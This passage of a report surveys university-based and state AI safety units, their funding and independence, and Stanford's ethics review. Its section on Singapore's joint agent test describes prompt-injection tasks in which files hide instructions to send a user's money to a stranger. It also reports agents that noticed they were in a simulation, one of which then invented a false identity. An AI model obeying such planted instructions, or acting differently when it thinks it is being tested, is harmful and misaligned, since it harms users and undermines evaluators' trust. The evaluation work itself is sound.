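No AI company, professor or state legislator seems to have publicly criticised the centre by late November. Four legislators praised it in January, but in Hochul's own press release, which was unlikely to include criticism. The RAISE Act has a more obvious opponent in the Trump administration, which wants one federal law instead of separate state laws. If Congress overrode the Act, the centre would lose the disclosures but could still test released models.

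### Claims to be the first

In January Hochul's office called the centre the "first-ever independent AI research center" at any American public university. This is wrong on any ordinary reading, because Berkeley, also a public university, has had a centre for AI safety research since 2016, and Binghamton itself had already set up an AI institute. In April 2025 Hochul announced $5 million for eight SUNY campuses. According to Pipe Dream's *BU to establish ‘Institute for AI and Society’*, the money would pay for that institute, an AI research centre at the University at Albany and a new department at Stony Brook University. The Albany centre studies AI's effects on public life, ethics and governance, according to University at Albany's *AI & Society Research Center*.

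The claim might be true if "independent" meant something specific, such as taking no money from AI companies, but Hochul's office did not define the word. The same announcement set the goal of making Binghamton the country's only public academic centre for foundational technical research into AI safety, security and transparency. Binghamton cannot meet that goal while Berkeley's existing centre does the same work.

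The November claim that New York has the first statewide AI research institute is also doubtful, because the University of Nebraska launched an AI institute across its four campuses nine months earlier. New York's network is broader in that it includes people from private as well as state universities.

Engadget's description of the centre as the nation's first state-run AI testing programme is easier to defend. A Maryland law enacted in July created an AI laboratory within the state's public university system. *Responsible AI, Education and Workforce Readiness* reports that state senator Benjamin Brooks, who co-sponsored the law, told a conference that the laboratory will help state agencies test AI tools before deploying them. Maryland may therefore have been first to create a state testing programme of some kind. New York can still plausibly claim the first programme for testing frontier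 models in general, whether or not a state agency wants to buy them. Binghamton makes the most modest claim, describing the centre on its website as "one of the nation's first" for ethical AI research.

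## Singapore's national AI safety institute at a university

The Digital Trust Centre (DTC) at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) became Singapore's AI Safety Institute in May 2024, giving it a national status that New York's centre at Binghamton lacks. The DTC tests AI models with its counterparts, most of which belong to governments.

### From digital trust to AI safety

The centre's original subject was "trust technologies" rather than AI safety. These include software that lets companies analyse data without exposing personal details, and tools to check how AI systems perform were only part of the plan. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, announced the centre in June 2022. IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022) lists four jobs for it: supporting research, helping companies turn research into products, giving businesses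 a place to experiment with data sharing, and training 100 researchers in digital trust.

The centre's money comes from two public bodies, the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates Singapore's telecommunications and media industries. They committed S$50 million over five years from 1 October 2022. This has to cover all four of the centre's jobs, and it is unclear how much goes to AI safety.

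The number of staff is also unclear. The centre's website lists Professor Lam Kwok Yan as executive director. The target of 100 researchers refers to people the centre will train, not its employees. The report on its largest joint test with other countries names 70 contributors from nine national bodies but not their employers, so it doesn't show how many work at NTU.

IMDA made the Digital Trust Centre the national institute on 22 May 2024, according to the centre's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* lists four research areas: testing, safe design and deployment, the risks of AI-generated content, and governance. NTU's page on the institute gives examples, such as using one language model to attack another and tracing harmful media to whoever made it. The page also mentions a plan to give models specialist knowledge,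 which would make them more useful but not obviously safer. It lists related projects at NTU, the National University of Singapore and the government research agency A*STAR on problems such as unfairness and made-up answers. More recently, the institute has begun to study AI agents and people's emotional dependence on AI.

### Who does what

IMDA, the institute's lead agency, develops baseline policy, deals with foreign governments and institutes, and shares the technical work with the DTC, according to the institute's website. NTU's researchers therefore don't have to negotiate with ministries. But because the reports credit "Singapore AISI" for this shared work, readers can't easily tell whether the university or the agency ran a particular test.

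Some of the institute's projects are bilateral. It has worked with Japan to translate local safety tests, with Canada to study whether AI judges are consistent across languages, and with South Korea to test whether agents leak data during routine tasks.

### The test of AI agents

The institute has also taken part in three joint exercises run by an international network of national institutes. The first was a pilot with the United States and Britain in November 2024, and the second covered chatbots in February 2025. The third tested AI agents, with Singapore leading the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain leading the part on cybersecurity. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources described the third exercise in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, published on 17 July 2025.

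In Singapore's part, described by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, the testers gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Most tasks came from public datasets, and Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud. The agents could use simulated tools, such as a file reader, that had no effect on the outside world. There were three kinds of task:

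| Situation | Example | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | Retrieve another person's chat history | Refuse |
| The user's request is harmless, but a file contains a hidden malicious instruction | The file tells the agent to send the user's money to a stranger | Ignore the hidden instruction |
| The user's request is harmless but vague or unknowingly risky | Post tweets from a file, one of which contains a password | Leave the password out, or ask first |

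Singapore ran the agents on Moonshot, its open-source testing software, and sent the other institutes records of what the agents did. People fluent in each language marked every attempt as a pass or a fail. The testers also had two other language models judge the same attempts, to find out whether software could replace the human markers.

The report does not name the models. Model A, the larger, closed-weight model, passed 46 per cent of tasks on average, ranging from 33 to 57 per cent across languages. Model B, the smaller, open-weight model, averaged 23 per cent, ranging from 14 to 35 per cent. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but not for both models or every kind of task.

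Model B did not necessarily behave dangerously in 77 per cent of cases, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use a tool. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out.

An agent could also look safe because it is incompetent. Canada's testers found that both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at following Farsi instructions in general. The testers expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

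The sample was small, and the main results come from a single run. If the 156 tasks were a random sample of possible tasks, a pass rate of 46 per cent would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way (1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.08). Many of the differences between languages are therefore too small to mean much.

The agents did much worse than the chatbots tested in the second exercise. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, averaged over ten languages, Mistral Large gave acceptable answers about 85 per cent of the time and Gemma 2 about 74 per cent. The gap between agents and chatbots suggests that models are less safe when they can act, but the two exercises used different models, tasks and definitions of success.

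### What the testers learned about their methods

The testers were more interested in their methods than in the scores. The AI judges were poor substitutes for people. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* puts their average disagreement with the human markers at about 23 per cent for one judge and 28 per cent for the other. They were usually too lenient. For example, they classed a task that asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts as harmless, though both people and software should have recognised it as malicious.

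Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A testing unit that wants to cover many languages cheaply would be tempted to use AI judges most where it has the fewest human speakers, which may be where the judges are least reliable.

Some simulated tools were also unrealistic. One simulated search tool for the software site GitHub did not accept a common search command, so agents that used the tool correctly made no progress. A few agents noticed that they were in a simulation. One of them complied with a request to invent a false identity and then advised using such simulations responsibly. It's hard to know whether it would have done the same with a real application form.

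The testers had to revise their marking instructions, which at first described only ways to fail. They also disagreed about whether some tasks were harmful, such as sending personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. They recommend settling these cases before a test begins. Translation caused further errors when someone changed a name in a task but not in the tool the agent needed for it.

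The cybersecurity part had similar problems. Testers from Britain, Australia and the European Union gave two open models 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. On one set of puzzles, a keyword search found signs of a fault in the testing environment in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's. One puzzle gave the wrong file name, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail, but anyone looking only at the scores would have attributed those failures to the model.

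The report's detailed results show that Model E got worse when testers increased the randomness of its answers, while Model F was largely unaffected. The list of key findings mistakenly reverses the two models, and UK AISI's summary repeats the error.

### How it compares with institutes inside government

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) identifies the British, American and Japanese institutes as the first wave. All three were technical government bodies that focused on advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. Britain's had about £100 million until 2030 and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million for 2024–25 and about a dozen staff. Singapore's S$50 million, then worth about US$37 million, is more than the American figure, but it covers five years and much more than AI safety.

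In October 2024 the study left open whether Singapore's institute would do the same kind of work as the first three. It described the DTC as a repurposed government body, which leaves out the university's role. Singapore has since led evaluations and run the models itself in the joint exercises, which answers much of the question about the institute's work.

The institutes inside government have changed more than Singapore's, which has kept its original name. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In late 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) count ten members, compared with the seven jurisdictions in the 2024 study, and note that the United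 States took no part in the third exercise. They found no later published exercise, so the network's most visible joint work may have stalled.

### India's hub

India's central team sits in government, not at a university as in Singapore, and commissions work from several universities and research institutes. It can pick a different specialist for each problem, and losing one partner would not close the institute. The two models overlap, because Singapore's DTC also runs grant competitions for other institutions.

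A hub may find it harder to keep a testing team together. Adan and colleagues argue from a study of African projects that project grants can pay for a good evaluation but are poorly suited to maintaining the staff and computers needed for the next one. India's hub would face the same problem if it had few engineers of its own and its partners had only short contracts.

It is unclear how much work India's hub had completed by late 2026. India was not among the ten members that Adan and colleagues counted that November, and the agent exercise tested Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute taking part. Indian researchers would have been well placed to check the AI judges in these languages, which were among those where the judges did worst. Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024 that people in India were thinking about AI in health, education and farming as well as safety, so joint tests of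 frontier models may not be the hub's priority.

### Independence and authority

One objection to this arrangement is that a university unit serving a government may lose its independence. In Singapore the concern extends beyond public funding. IMDA, which pays for the institute and shares its technical work, also promotes the digital economy and signed an AI safety partnership with Microsoft in June 2026, as CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026) reports.

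The state also has money in a company whose models it plans to evaluate. On 14 October 2026 Anthropic agreed to hold technical exchanges with the Singapore government on testing Anthropic's models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety and security*, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a US$30 billion investment round in Anthropic in February. Nothing suggests that GIC has interfered with a test. But if the institute found a serious fault in an Anthropic model, publishing the finding could cost the government money.

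The joint exercises do not show how the institute would handle such a conflict. The second exercise named its two models but did not match them to their scores, and the third named neither the agents nor the judges. Leaving out these details is reasonable in small tests meant to improve methods, but it also spared the developers embarrassment. A published, unfavourable result about a named model from a partner company would be much better evidence of the institute's independence.

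The institute also has no evident power to make a company hand over a model or fix a fault. Putting it inside a ministry would not necessarily change that, since the British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers either. The European Union's AI Office has them because a law made it a regulator. A university unit with a national title must avoid letting the public assume that it has such powers, or that a model is safe because the national institute has tested it.

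Singapore reduces this risk by leaving official decisions to IMDA. In October 2026 the agency announced a testing guide for AI agents, a scheme to accredit private testing firms, and a taskforce on AI-enabled cyberattacks (Telecompaper, *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*; AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). NTU's researchers can contribute evidence without having to decide which firms are competent.

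In return, the university gets a place among national institutes. A professor's research group would have struggled to persuade eight other national bodies to translate tasks and mark the results. But membership alone does not give an institute control of the exercises. Adan and colleagues found that the lead institutes ran the models in every exercise, and found no record of Kenya or Canada running any. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them and set the scoring framework. Singapore's advantage came from its own software and a team that could use it, as well as its official title.

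The institute's funding is less secure than its national title suggests. The five-year grant ends in 2027 and lasts no longer than the ones Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley's centre. A government might be more embarrassed than a foundation to let its national institute close, but it could move the title and the money to IMDA and leave NTU with an ordinary research centre.

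## Units supported by companies

Some university units get money or computing from companies, while Singapore's institute runs on public money. A single sponsor paid for Northwestern University's safety centre. A group of companies pays for research at a centre that Northeastern University shares with three other universities. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised computing time to British researchers.

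| | Northwestern | Northeastern and partners | Nvidia's pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | $7 million over three years | Members' fees of $25,000 or $50,000 a year, plus a federal grant | Computing worth $50 million a year for five years |
| Who chooses projects | An executive committee | A board of the member companies | Not announced |
| Who owns results | Not public | The universities, with free licences for members | Not announced |
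| Can a sponsor delay publication? | Not public | Members can request a delay; the maximum length is not public | Not announced |
| After the first funding period | No public renewal or closure | Still in its first period | Pledged only in October 2026 |

### Northwestern and Underwriters Laboratories

Northwestern announced its Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI) in February 2022. According to Campus Technology's *Research Hub to Explore Safety and Equity in AI*, Underwriters Laboratories committed $7 million over three years and would jointly lead the centre's research and operations.

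Northwestern lists the centre among its industry partnerships, but The Daily Northwestern's *Northwestern creates new research hub focused on artificial intelligence* (2022) describes the sponsor, now called UL Research Institutes, as a non-profit. UL Solutions, a company with the same origins, tests and certifies products for a fee, so the wider organisation might gain if AI products needed certificates too. It would lose much less than an AI developer if the centre found a fault in a popular model.

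CASMI passed much of its support on to researchers at other universities. Its *Call for Proposals* offered $250,000 to $275,000 per project for up to two years. A panel of advisers recommended projects, and the centre's executive committee made the final choice. The call doesn't name the committee's members, so it is unclear how many came from the sponsor. Researchers had "full autonomy" to carry out their projects, but they had to report every quarter and show enough progress in the first year to keep their funding for the second.

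The centre influenced topics mainly through the proposals it invited. It wanted methods that people who build or evaluate AI could use, and warned that theoretical work on ethics or on the formal properties of machine learning was less likely to be selected. A proposal for work like CHAI's paper on the off-switch game would probably have had little chance. The topics still varied widely, and CASMI's *Projects* includes research on manipulative design in consumer products, the risks of building on large pre-trained models, and predictive policing.

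A master agreement between Northwestern and UL Research Institutes governs the grants, and the other universities had to sign contracts under it. Neither party appears to have published the agreement. Under the call, the projects' results should be public "to the extent possible", which could allow them to be withheld for reasons ranging from patient privacy to a sponsor's objection.

The first three years ended in early 2025, and what happened afterwards is hard to establish. The centre won a Chicago Innovation Award in November 2024, and as of July 2026 the newest item on its news page was from December 2024. A conference programme, MDS-Rely's *2025 Chicago Summer Forum*, still listed the computer scientist Kristian Hammond as the centre's director in May 2025, and the CASMI website still listed UL Research Institutes as its sponsor in June 2026. The centre may have continued quietly, but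 there is no sign of a new call for proposals. If it has stopped, it did so without a public closure like FHI's, which let people examine what had gone wrong there.

### A centre whose members vote

Ohio State University leads the Center on Responsible AI and Governance (CRAIG), with Baylor, Northeastern and Rutgers as partners, although Northeastern's publicity calls the centre "Northeastern's". The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research, made the award in August 2025 under a programme for centres that universities run with industry. According to Smith and Barnett (2026), in *CRAIG -- Moritz College of Law Center*, NSF pays for administration, the universities provide staff and buildings, and the members fund the research. NSF's contribution is $1.47 million, according to Ohio State Alumni Magazine.

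CRAIG lists 11 members, including Meta, Cisco, Ford, Merck and the insurer Nationwide. Most of them, unlike Meta, use AI more than they build it. A full member pays $50,000 a year and gets two votes on the centre's industry board, while an associate member pays $25,000 and gets one.

The centre says each dollar of fees yields about $17 in research value. One way to reach that figure is to assume that all 11 members pay the full fee, which comes to $550,000 a year, and that NSF's grant is spread over five years, which adds $294,000 a year. The sum is about $844,000, or about 17 times one member's fee. On that calculation, about a third of the "research value" is NSF's money for administration, and most of the rest is other companies' fees.

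Members choose the projects in a yearly competition. In 2026 CRAIG ran it as follows:

1. The centre consulted its members about research priorities and published a call on 1 April.
2. Faculty at the four universities sent in short proposals by 27 April.
3. The centre's leaders and the members picked eight to ten finalists and gave them comments.
4. The finalists presented their ideas to the industry board in early June.
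5. The board decided which to fund by 15 June.

Most awards were to be $50,000 to $75,000 for one year, with an industry adviser for each project. The judging criteria included "Responsiveness to Industry Needs", meaning practical value to the members.

Four projects won, all led from Ohio State. One would check which data AI agents access, one would attack agents to find security faults, and one would enforce and record the instructions they follow. The fourth would study how companies can use "lean" management methods to spread responsible AI. All four could be useful, and the three on agents are close to what New York's testers want to study. The call for proposals also covered legal liability, AI's harm to the environment and its effects on workers' health, but none of the winning titles mentions these subjects.

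The winning titles also do not mention a problem that John Basl, the philosopher who leads Northeastern's part of the centre, described when it opened. He worried that if every employer used the same hiring model, an applicant it scored poorly would have nowhere else to apply. Nobody outside the centre knows whether anyone proposed a project on this problem. One round of four awards is too small to show a bias, but the pattern is what one would expect if companies prefer research they can use.

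Cansu Canca, who directs Northeastern University's Responsible AI Practice, defends the arrangement in the university's *Meet CRAIG, Northeastern’s groundbreaking responsible AI center*. Companies name problems and academics propose ways to study them, which she thinks removes "any doubt that industry influences our research or our objectivity". This is plausible for how the researchers analyse their data, but it can't be right about their topics, because the centre advertises to companies that members "directly shape the center's research agenda".

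CRAIG's rules on ownership and publication are clearer than Northwestern's because NSF requires all such centres to use the same basic contract. Under NSF's *Membership Agreement*, the universities own any inventions, and members may use them without paying royalties if they help with patent costs. Researchers have the right to publish, but members may read a paper first and ask for a delay if they justify the request in writing. The contract lets each centre set the maximum delay, and CRAIG does not appear to have published its limit.

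CRAIG is still in its first funding period. NSF rules from 2017 made renewal depend partly on whether a centre had kept enough members, and a member can leave by giving notice. If that rule still applies, the centre's leaders have a strong reason to keep the companies satisfied. In mid-2026 NSF was not accepting proposals under the programme and expected to issue new rules later in the year.

### Nvidia's pledge

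On 14 October 2026, Nvidia pledged computing time with a stated value of $250 million to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. The universities will not receive that sum in cash.

Most of the computing will go to British researchers in general. Nvidia says some will support Imperial College London and two laboratories, but has not specified how much. The laboratories are BOLD, led by the University of Oxford, and SOFAIR, led by University College London (UCL). BOLD works on AI that keeps learning alongside people, and SOFAIR works on new open-source designs. Both develop AI as well as study its safety, so it will matter whether the computing is used for safety experiments or for capabilities that the laboratories would have pursued anyway.

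At $2 an hour per AI processor, $50 million a year would pay for 25 million hours, enough to run about 2,850 processors all year. At $4, it would pay for half as many. Nvidia will buy the computing time from British companies that run its chips, but the parties have yet to agree on the suppliers and commercial terms.

The announcement doesn't say who will choose projects, who will own the results or whether Nvidia may see papers before publication. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) reported a week later that Imperial had given no details of the departments or projects that would benefit. Nvidia has already set the main themes, which are secure agents, the security of open models and defences against real threats. Some of the research will use Nvidia's software for running agents safely.

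Nvidia has a commercial interest in this work even if it never interferes with a paper. Companies that trust AI agents will use more of them, which requires more chips. In 2025 Nvidia announced that it and its partners would invest up to £11 billion in British data centres. Research that made agents safer would benefit both the public and Nvidia. A study that recommended much less computing for frontier models would go against Nvidia's interests, and would also need little of what Nvidia is giving away.

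### What companies can offer

Computing is the easiest benefit of company support to measure. Testing an agent repeatedly uses a lot of it, and training models with and without a safeguard to see whether the safeguard works uses even more. Few academic grants can pay for computing on the scale of Nvidia's pledge.

Companies also hold data that nobody else can collect, including the usage figures that public incident trackers lack. An insurer or carmaker that uses AI every day could report how often its systems fail. CRAIG's industry advisers are supposed to help researchers get and share such data, although the members decide what to release.

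Company engineers know which problems arise in practice. After the Hugging Face breach, an academic without OpenAI's records would have had to guess how the agents coordinated. Many firms are only beginning to work on responsible AI and want basic solutions, while academics often prefer to study experimental ones. A joint centre can make the academics test their ideas on systems people use. But according to Canca, responsible AI is usually the first part of a project to lose its funding, even in ordinary companies.

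CRAIG also plans to support 30 doctoral researchers over five years and to offer other students internships and courses. This could help a safety unit recruit, but it also gives member companies early access to graduates. NSF says companies join such centres partly to find staff and to use the results in their proprietary projects.

### The Grey Hoodie study

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla made a well-known case against company money in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). They argue that large technology companies use research funding, much as tobacco companies once did, to look socially responsible, influence universities' events and decisions, steer scientists towards convenient questions, and find sympathetic academics.

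The preprint "The Grey Hoodie Project" examined the CVs of AI researchers on the computer science faculties of Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and the University of Toronto to see how common company funding was. Will Knight reported the main counts in Wired (2020). Of 135 researchers, 52 had not published enough information to classify. Of the other 83, 48 (58 per cent) had received a grant, fellowship or similar support from at least one of 14 technology companies. The share was the same among a smaller group who worked on AI ethics. When the study also counted ties such as internships and joint appointments, 32 of 33 ethics researchers had one.

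The 58 per cent figure is uncertain because 52 researchers were unclassified. The true share would be 36 per cent if none of them had company money and 74 per cent if all of them had. The four universities are also among the best-known in the field and probably attract more company funding than most. The count covers a whole career, so a student fellowship from ten years earlier counts the same as a large current grant.

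The study shows how hard it would be for a legislature, for example, to find a senior ethics researcher with no connection to the industry to advise it. A financial tie is not evidence of bias, and the study doesn't show whether the money changed anyone's views, because it didn't compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers.

The comparison with tobacco is useful for identifying tactics but weaker as evidence of motive. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, which showed that executives funded research to create doubt about a danger they already knew of. No similar documents exist for AI research funding. Cigarettes also have one main, well-established harm, whereas AI has many uses, and companies have ordinary reasons to pay computer scientists to improve it. A professor who accepts computing from Nvidia to make agents more secure is in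 a different position from a doctor whom a cigarette company paid to dispute the link between smoking and cancer.

### Evidence of an effect

*A narrowing of AI research?* (2022), by Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, compared the topics of AI papers with and without company participants. The companies' research covered a narrower range of subjects. It concentrated on methods that need large amounts of data and computing, and focused less on AI's social and ethical implications and on uses in health. The comparison covers companies' own researchers and their collaborators, so it does not show what happens when a university group accepts a grant.

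*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman et al., 2026) found that about half of the studies it examined in leading journals had authors with ties to the industry, and that most of those ties were undisclosed. Studies with such ties were less likely to focus on the effects of a platform's overall design. But scientists who were already interested in other questions may have been more willing to work with the companies, so industry money may not have caused the difference in topics.

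*Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), by Tania Babina and colleagues, partly avoids this problem by studying researchers at 22 US universities whose fields had suddenly lost federal funding, a change the researchers had not chosen. These researchers published less and patented more, and private companies were more likely to own the patents, partly because company money had replaced some of the federal funding. The study covers many fields and does not examine AI safety in particular, but its findings suggest that the source of money can affect whether results become public.

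Medicine has better evidence on whether company funding affects a study's conclusions, because many trials test similar treatments. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. No comparable study of AI safety research seems to exist. It would require many teams to test the same models, some with the developer's money and some without.

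### How well the safeguards work

Pooling money from several companies limits the influence of any one of them. If all 11 of CRAIG's members paid the full fee, Meta would have 2 of 22 votes and could not block a project by itself. Pooling helps less when the members' interests coincide. If a researcher proposed studying whether insurers' AI systems wrongly reject claims, the two insurance companies on CRAIG's list would have only four votes, but the carmakers and the steel company might see no reason to pay for the study. CRAIG also restricts itself to research of shared interest, which makes it poorly suited to testing one member's product.

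A right to publish would stop a sponsor from suppressing a finished study with unfavorable results, provided the contract also sets a short limit on delays. Thirty days would give a company time to fix a security fault, but a year might let it replace the model and dismiss the findings as out of date.

The right does not protect a researcher who needs more money. CRAIG's projects last one year, so a researcher who publishes an embarrassing result may soon have to ask the same companies for more support. Longer awards would help, as would a rule that members who object to a published result cannot vote on the researcher's next proposal.

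Disclosure takes little effort and makes the other safeguards easier to check, but readers need more than the sponsor's name. They would need the master agreement for Northwestern's centre, the maximum publication delay at CRAIG, and the rules for allocating computing time under Nvidia's pledge. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' results suggest that voluntary disclosure is unreliable, so universities would do better to publish these terms themselves than to leave it to each author. Even complete disclosure only helps people judge existing studies, and does not produce research on questions that no sponsor wanted to fund. The remedies proposed for charitable donors such as CHAI's have the same limitation.

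Mixed funding lets a unit use one source to study what another would refuse to fund, but only if each source can pay for a complete project. NSF's grant to CRAIG covers administration, so it can't replace the companies' research money. Nvidia's support comes as computing, which doesn't cover salaries. British universities will need other money for researchers, which leaves them some independence, but a team could still have only Nvidia's computers on which to test Nvidia's software.

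A public body could reduce that risk by choosing the projects itself and reserving some of the computing for studies outside Nvidia's themes. The terms are not yet settled, so the universities can ask for this before they come to depend on the computers.

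## Oversight of a university's own AI work

A university can set conditions on the AI projects that it funds or runs, whereas New York's testers need a developer's consent to examine an unreleased model. Stanford University sets such conditions through a grant programme, and the University of California has adopted a plan for the AI tools that its campuses buy and use. Neither created a dedicated unit. Stanford relies mostly on professors who have other duties, and the University of California's plan relies on campus councils.

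### What research ethics boards miss

American universities already have ethics committees, called institutional review boards (IRBs), that must approve research on people before it starts. Their principles come from the Belmont Report of 1979, which responded to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, in which government doctors left Black men untreated. An IRB checks, for example, that researchers will get participants' consent and keep their data secure.

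Much AI research has no participants in this sense. Many IRBs decline to review projects that study an algorithm rather than human behaviour. Even when a project involves volunteers, the board looks only at what could happen to them. The Common Rule, the federal regulation that governs IRBs, says that a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, people generally interpret this to mean that IRBs should not review risks to society.

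In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, the Stanford bioethicist David Magnus describes a team developing wearable robotic devices. The team had thought carefully about the risks to people who would try the devices in the laboratory, but had not considered the privacy problems that could arise once people wore them in everyday life.

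Some academics would rather extend existing boards than create new ones. Dubljević (2024), in *Colleges and universities are important stakeholders for regulating large language models*, argues that IRBs have the authority and independence that ethics teams in technology companies lacked. He thinks universities could adapt IRBs to research that uses AI, if scrutiny is proportionate to the risk. Microsoft's research ethics programme already considers effects on communities and societies, so a board with a wider remit can work. But Dubljević does not discuss the Common Rule's wording, which an American university would have to work around, as Stanford did by setting up a separate review.

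### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The idea for Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) came from an email about a rejected grant application. In the email, the philosopher Debra Satz remarked that institutional review boards (IRBs) consider risks to human subjects but not to human society. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist on the same application, connected her point to funding, since most AI researchers at Stanford can work without an IRB's approval but still need money. In 2020 Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) agreed to withhold its grants until applicants had completed an ethics review.

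Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the process:

1. **Statement.** Applicants describe their project's risks to society as a whole, to particular groups and to the wider world. They then set out principles for reducing those risks and say how their research design follows them.
2. **Merit review.** HAI judges the proposals in the usual way and forwards only the ones it wants to fund.
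3. **Panel review.** At least two panellists read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, a score that the applicants never see.
4. **Discussion.** The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals, then decides which to clear and which to send back.
5. **Reply.** Researchers whose proposals come back answer the comments, in writing or at a meeting, and may have to do so more than once.
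6. **Recommendation.** The panel advises HAI, which makes the final decision and releases the money.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back 16 of them (39 per cent), including all six large proposals and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project.

Some of the resulting commitments were modest. A team that wanted to detect stress at work acknowledged that oppressive employers could use its sensors for surveillance, but at first promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, the researchers replied with plans to protect their data, which did not address what a company might do with the technology later. They then agreed to explain the privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project, though a company could still copy the sensor and leave those features out.

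In another case, researchers proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. While writing their statement, they realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor who used it, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and asked the panel for help. In response, the ESR developed a framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine. This is the clearest case of the review dealing with a danger that even people who define AI safety narrowly would recognise.

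### What the Stanford evidence shows

Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey after the first year. All were willing to go through the review again, although 37 per cent of those whose proposals had not come back would do so only if HAI required it. Fifty-eight per cent said the process had influenced their project's design. The journal version, *Ethics and society review*, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent, so the survey cannot establish that the review influenced the design of most projects.

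The interviews support a more cautious conclusion. Of 16 researchers, four named a concrete change they had made, and two of those described major changes. Six more said it was too early to point to a change but expected the review to shape their work. One engineer's team was considering making privacy its main research question, with smart buildings as one application.

The panel also noticed risks that the applicants had missed. It raised at least one new issue for 26 of the 35 smaller projects, including 18 of the 25 that it cleared without asking for a reply. Applicants may also have been more careful because they knew that colleagues would read their statements. One engineer described a team spending two hours thinking up bad uses of its technology to avoid embarrassment in front of the panel.

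The study had no comparison group and did not measure researchers' attitudes beforehand. A few applicants had chosen the grant programme partly because of the review, so they were probably more favourable to it than the average computer scientist. The survey left out the six large projects, all of which the panel had sent back. Researchers reported their own changes, and nobody has shown that those changes prevented harm. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) says that earlier studies of ethics reviews at AI conferences have a similar gap, because they did not consider whether the reviews shape research.

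### Expansion and present state

The founders hoped to extend the review to other subjects and universities. The Stanford Daily reported that researchers had begun asking the panel for advice outside the grant process, that its organisers were expanding beyond HAI, and that students in a design course were doing a mock review.

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, involving over 250 researchers and $67 million. These figures come from *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, a letter that Waeiss, Huang and colleagues (2024) sent to the National Science Foundation. That is roughly 35 proposals a year, so the ESR's annual volume had apparently grown little since its first year. It is unclear whether any other university has adopted the ESR.

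The letter also lists the most common risks in HAI's projects. Bias appeared in 80 per cent, deliberate misuse in 61 per cent and worsening inequality in 60 per cent. Stanford HAI (2024) gives seven common categories, which do not include loss of human control over an AI system. Its absence may be reasonable for projects on cancer diagnosis or lesson planning, but it means the ESR's record provides little evidence of how well such a panel would review research on highly autonomous agents.

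Stanford HAI still uses the review process. Its *2026 Seed Grants* call for proposals, with a deadline of 18 August, asked for a one-page ethics statement and offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each. The call lists the review's recommendations among seven selection criteria but does not give their weight. The review therefore covers under $2 million of spending in that competition. A Stanford researcher who gets the same money from a company or a federal agency does not have to go through the review for that grant.

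### The University of California's plan

The University of California looked mainly at AI that affects its own patients, employees and students. In August 2020 Michael Drake, then its president, convened a working group of 32 faculty and staff from all ten campuses. Stuart Russell, who directs Berkeley's CHAI, helped lead the group. McMillan, writing for the university's newsroom, reports that Drake later adopted its recommendations.

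The group studied four areas in which it thought AI could do the most harm: health, human resources, policing and campus safety, and the student experience. Universities were already starting to review CVs with software and answer admissions questions with chatbots. According to Brandie Nonnecke, another of the group's leaders, universities often bought such tools one at a time, without systematically checking whether the tools were fair, accurate or reliable.

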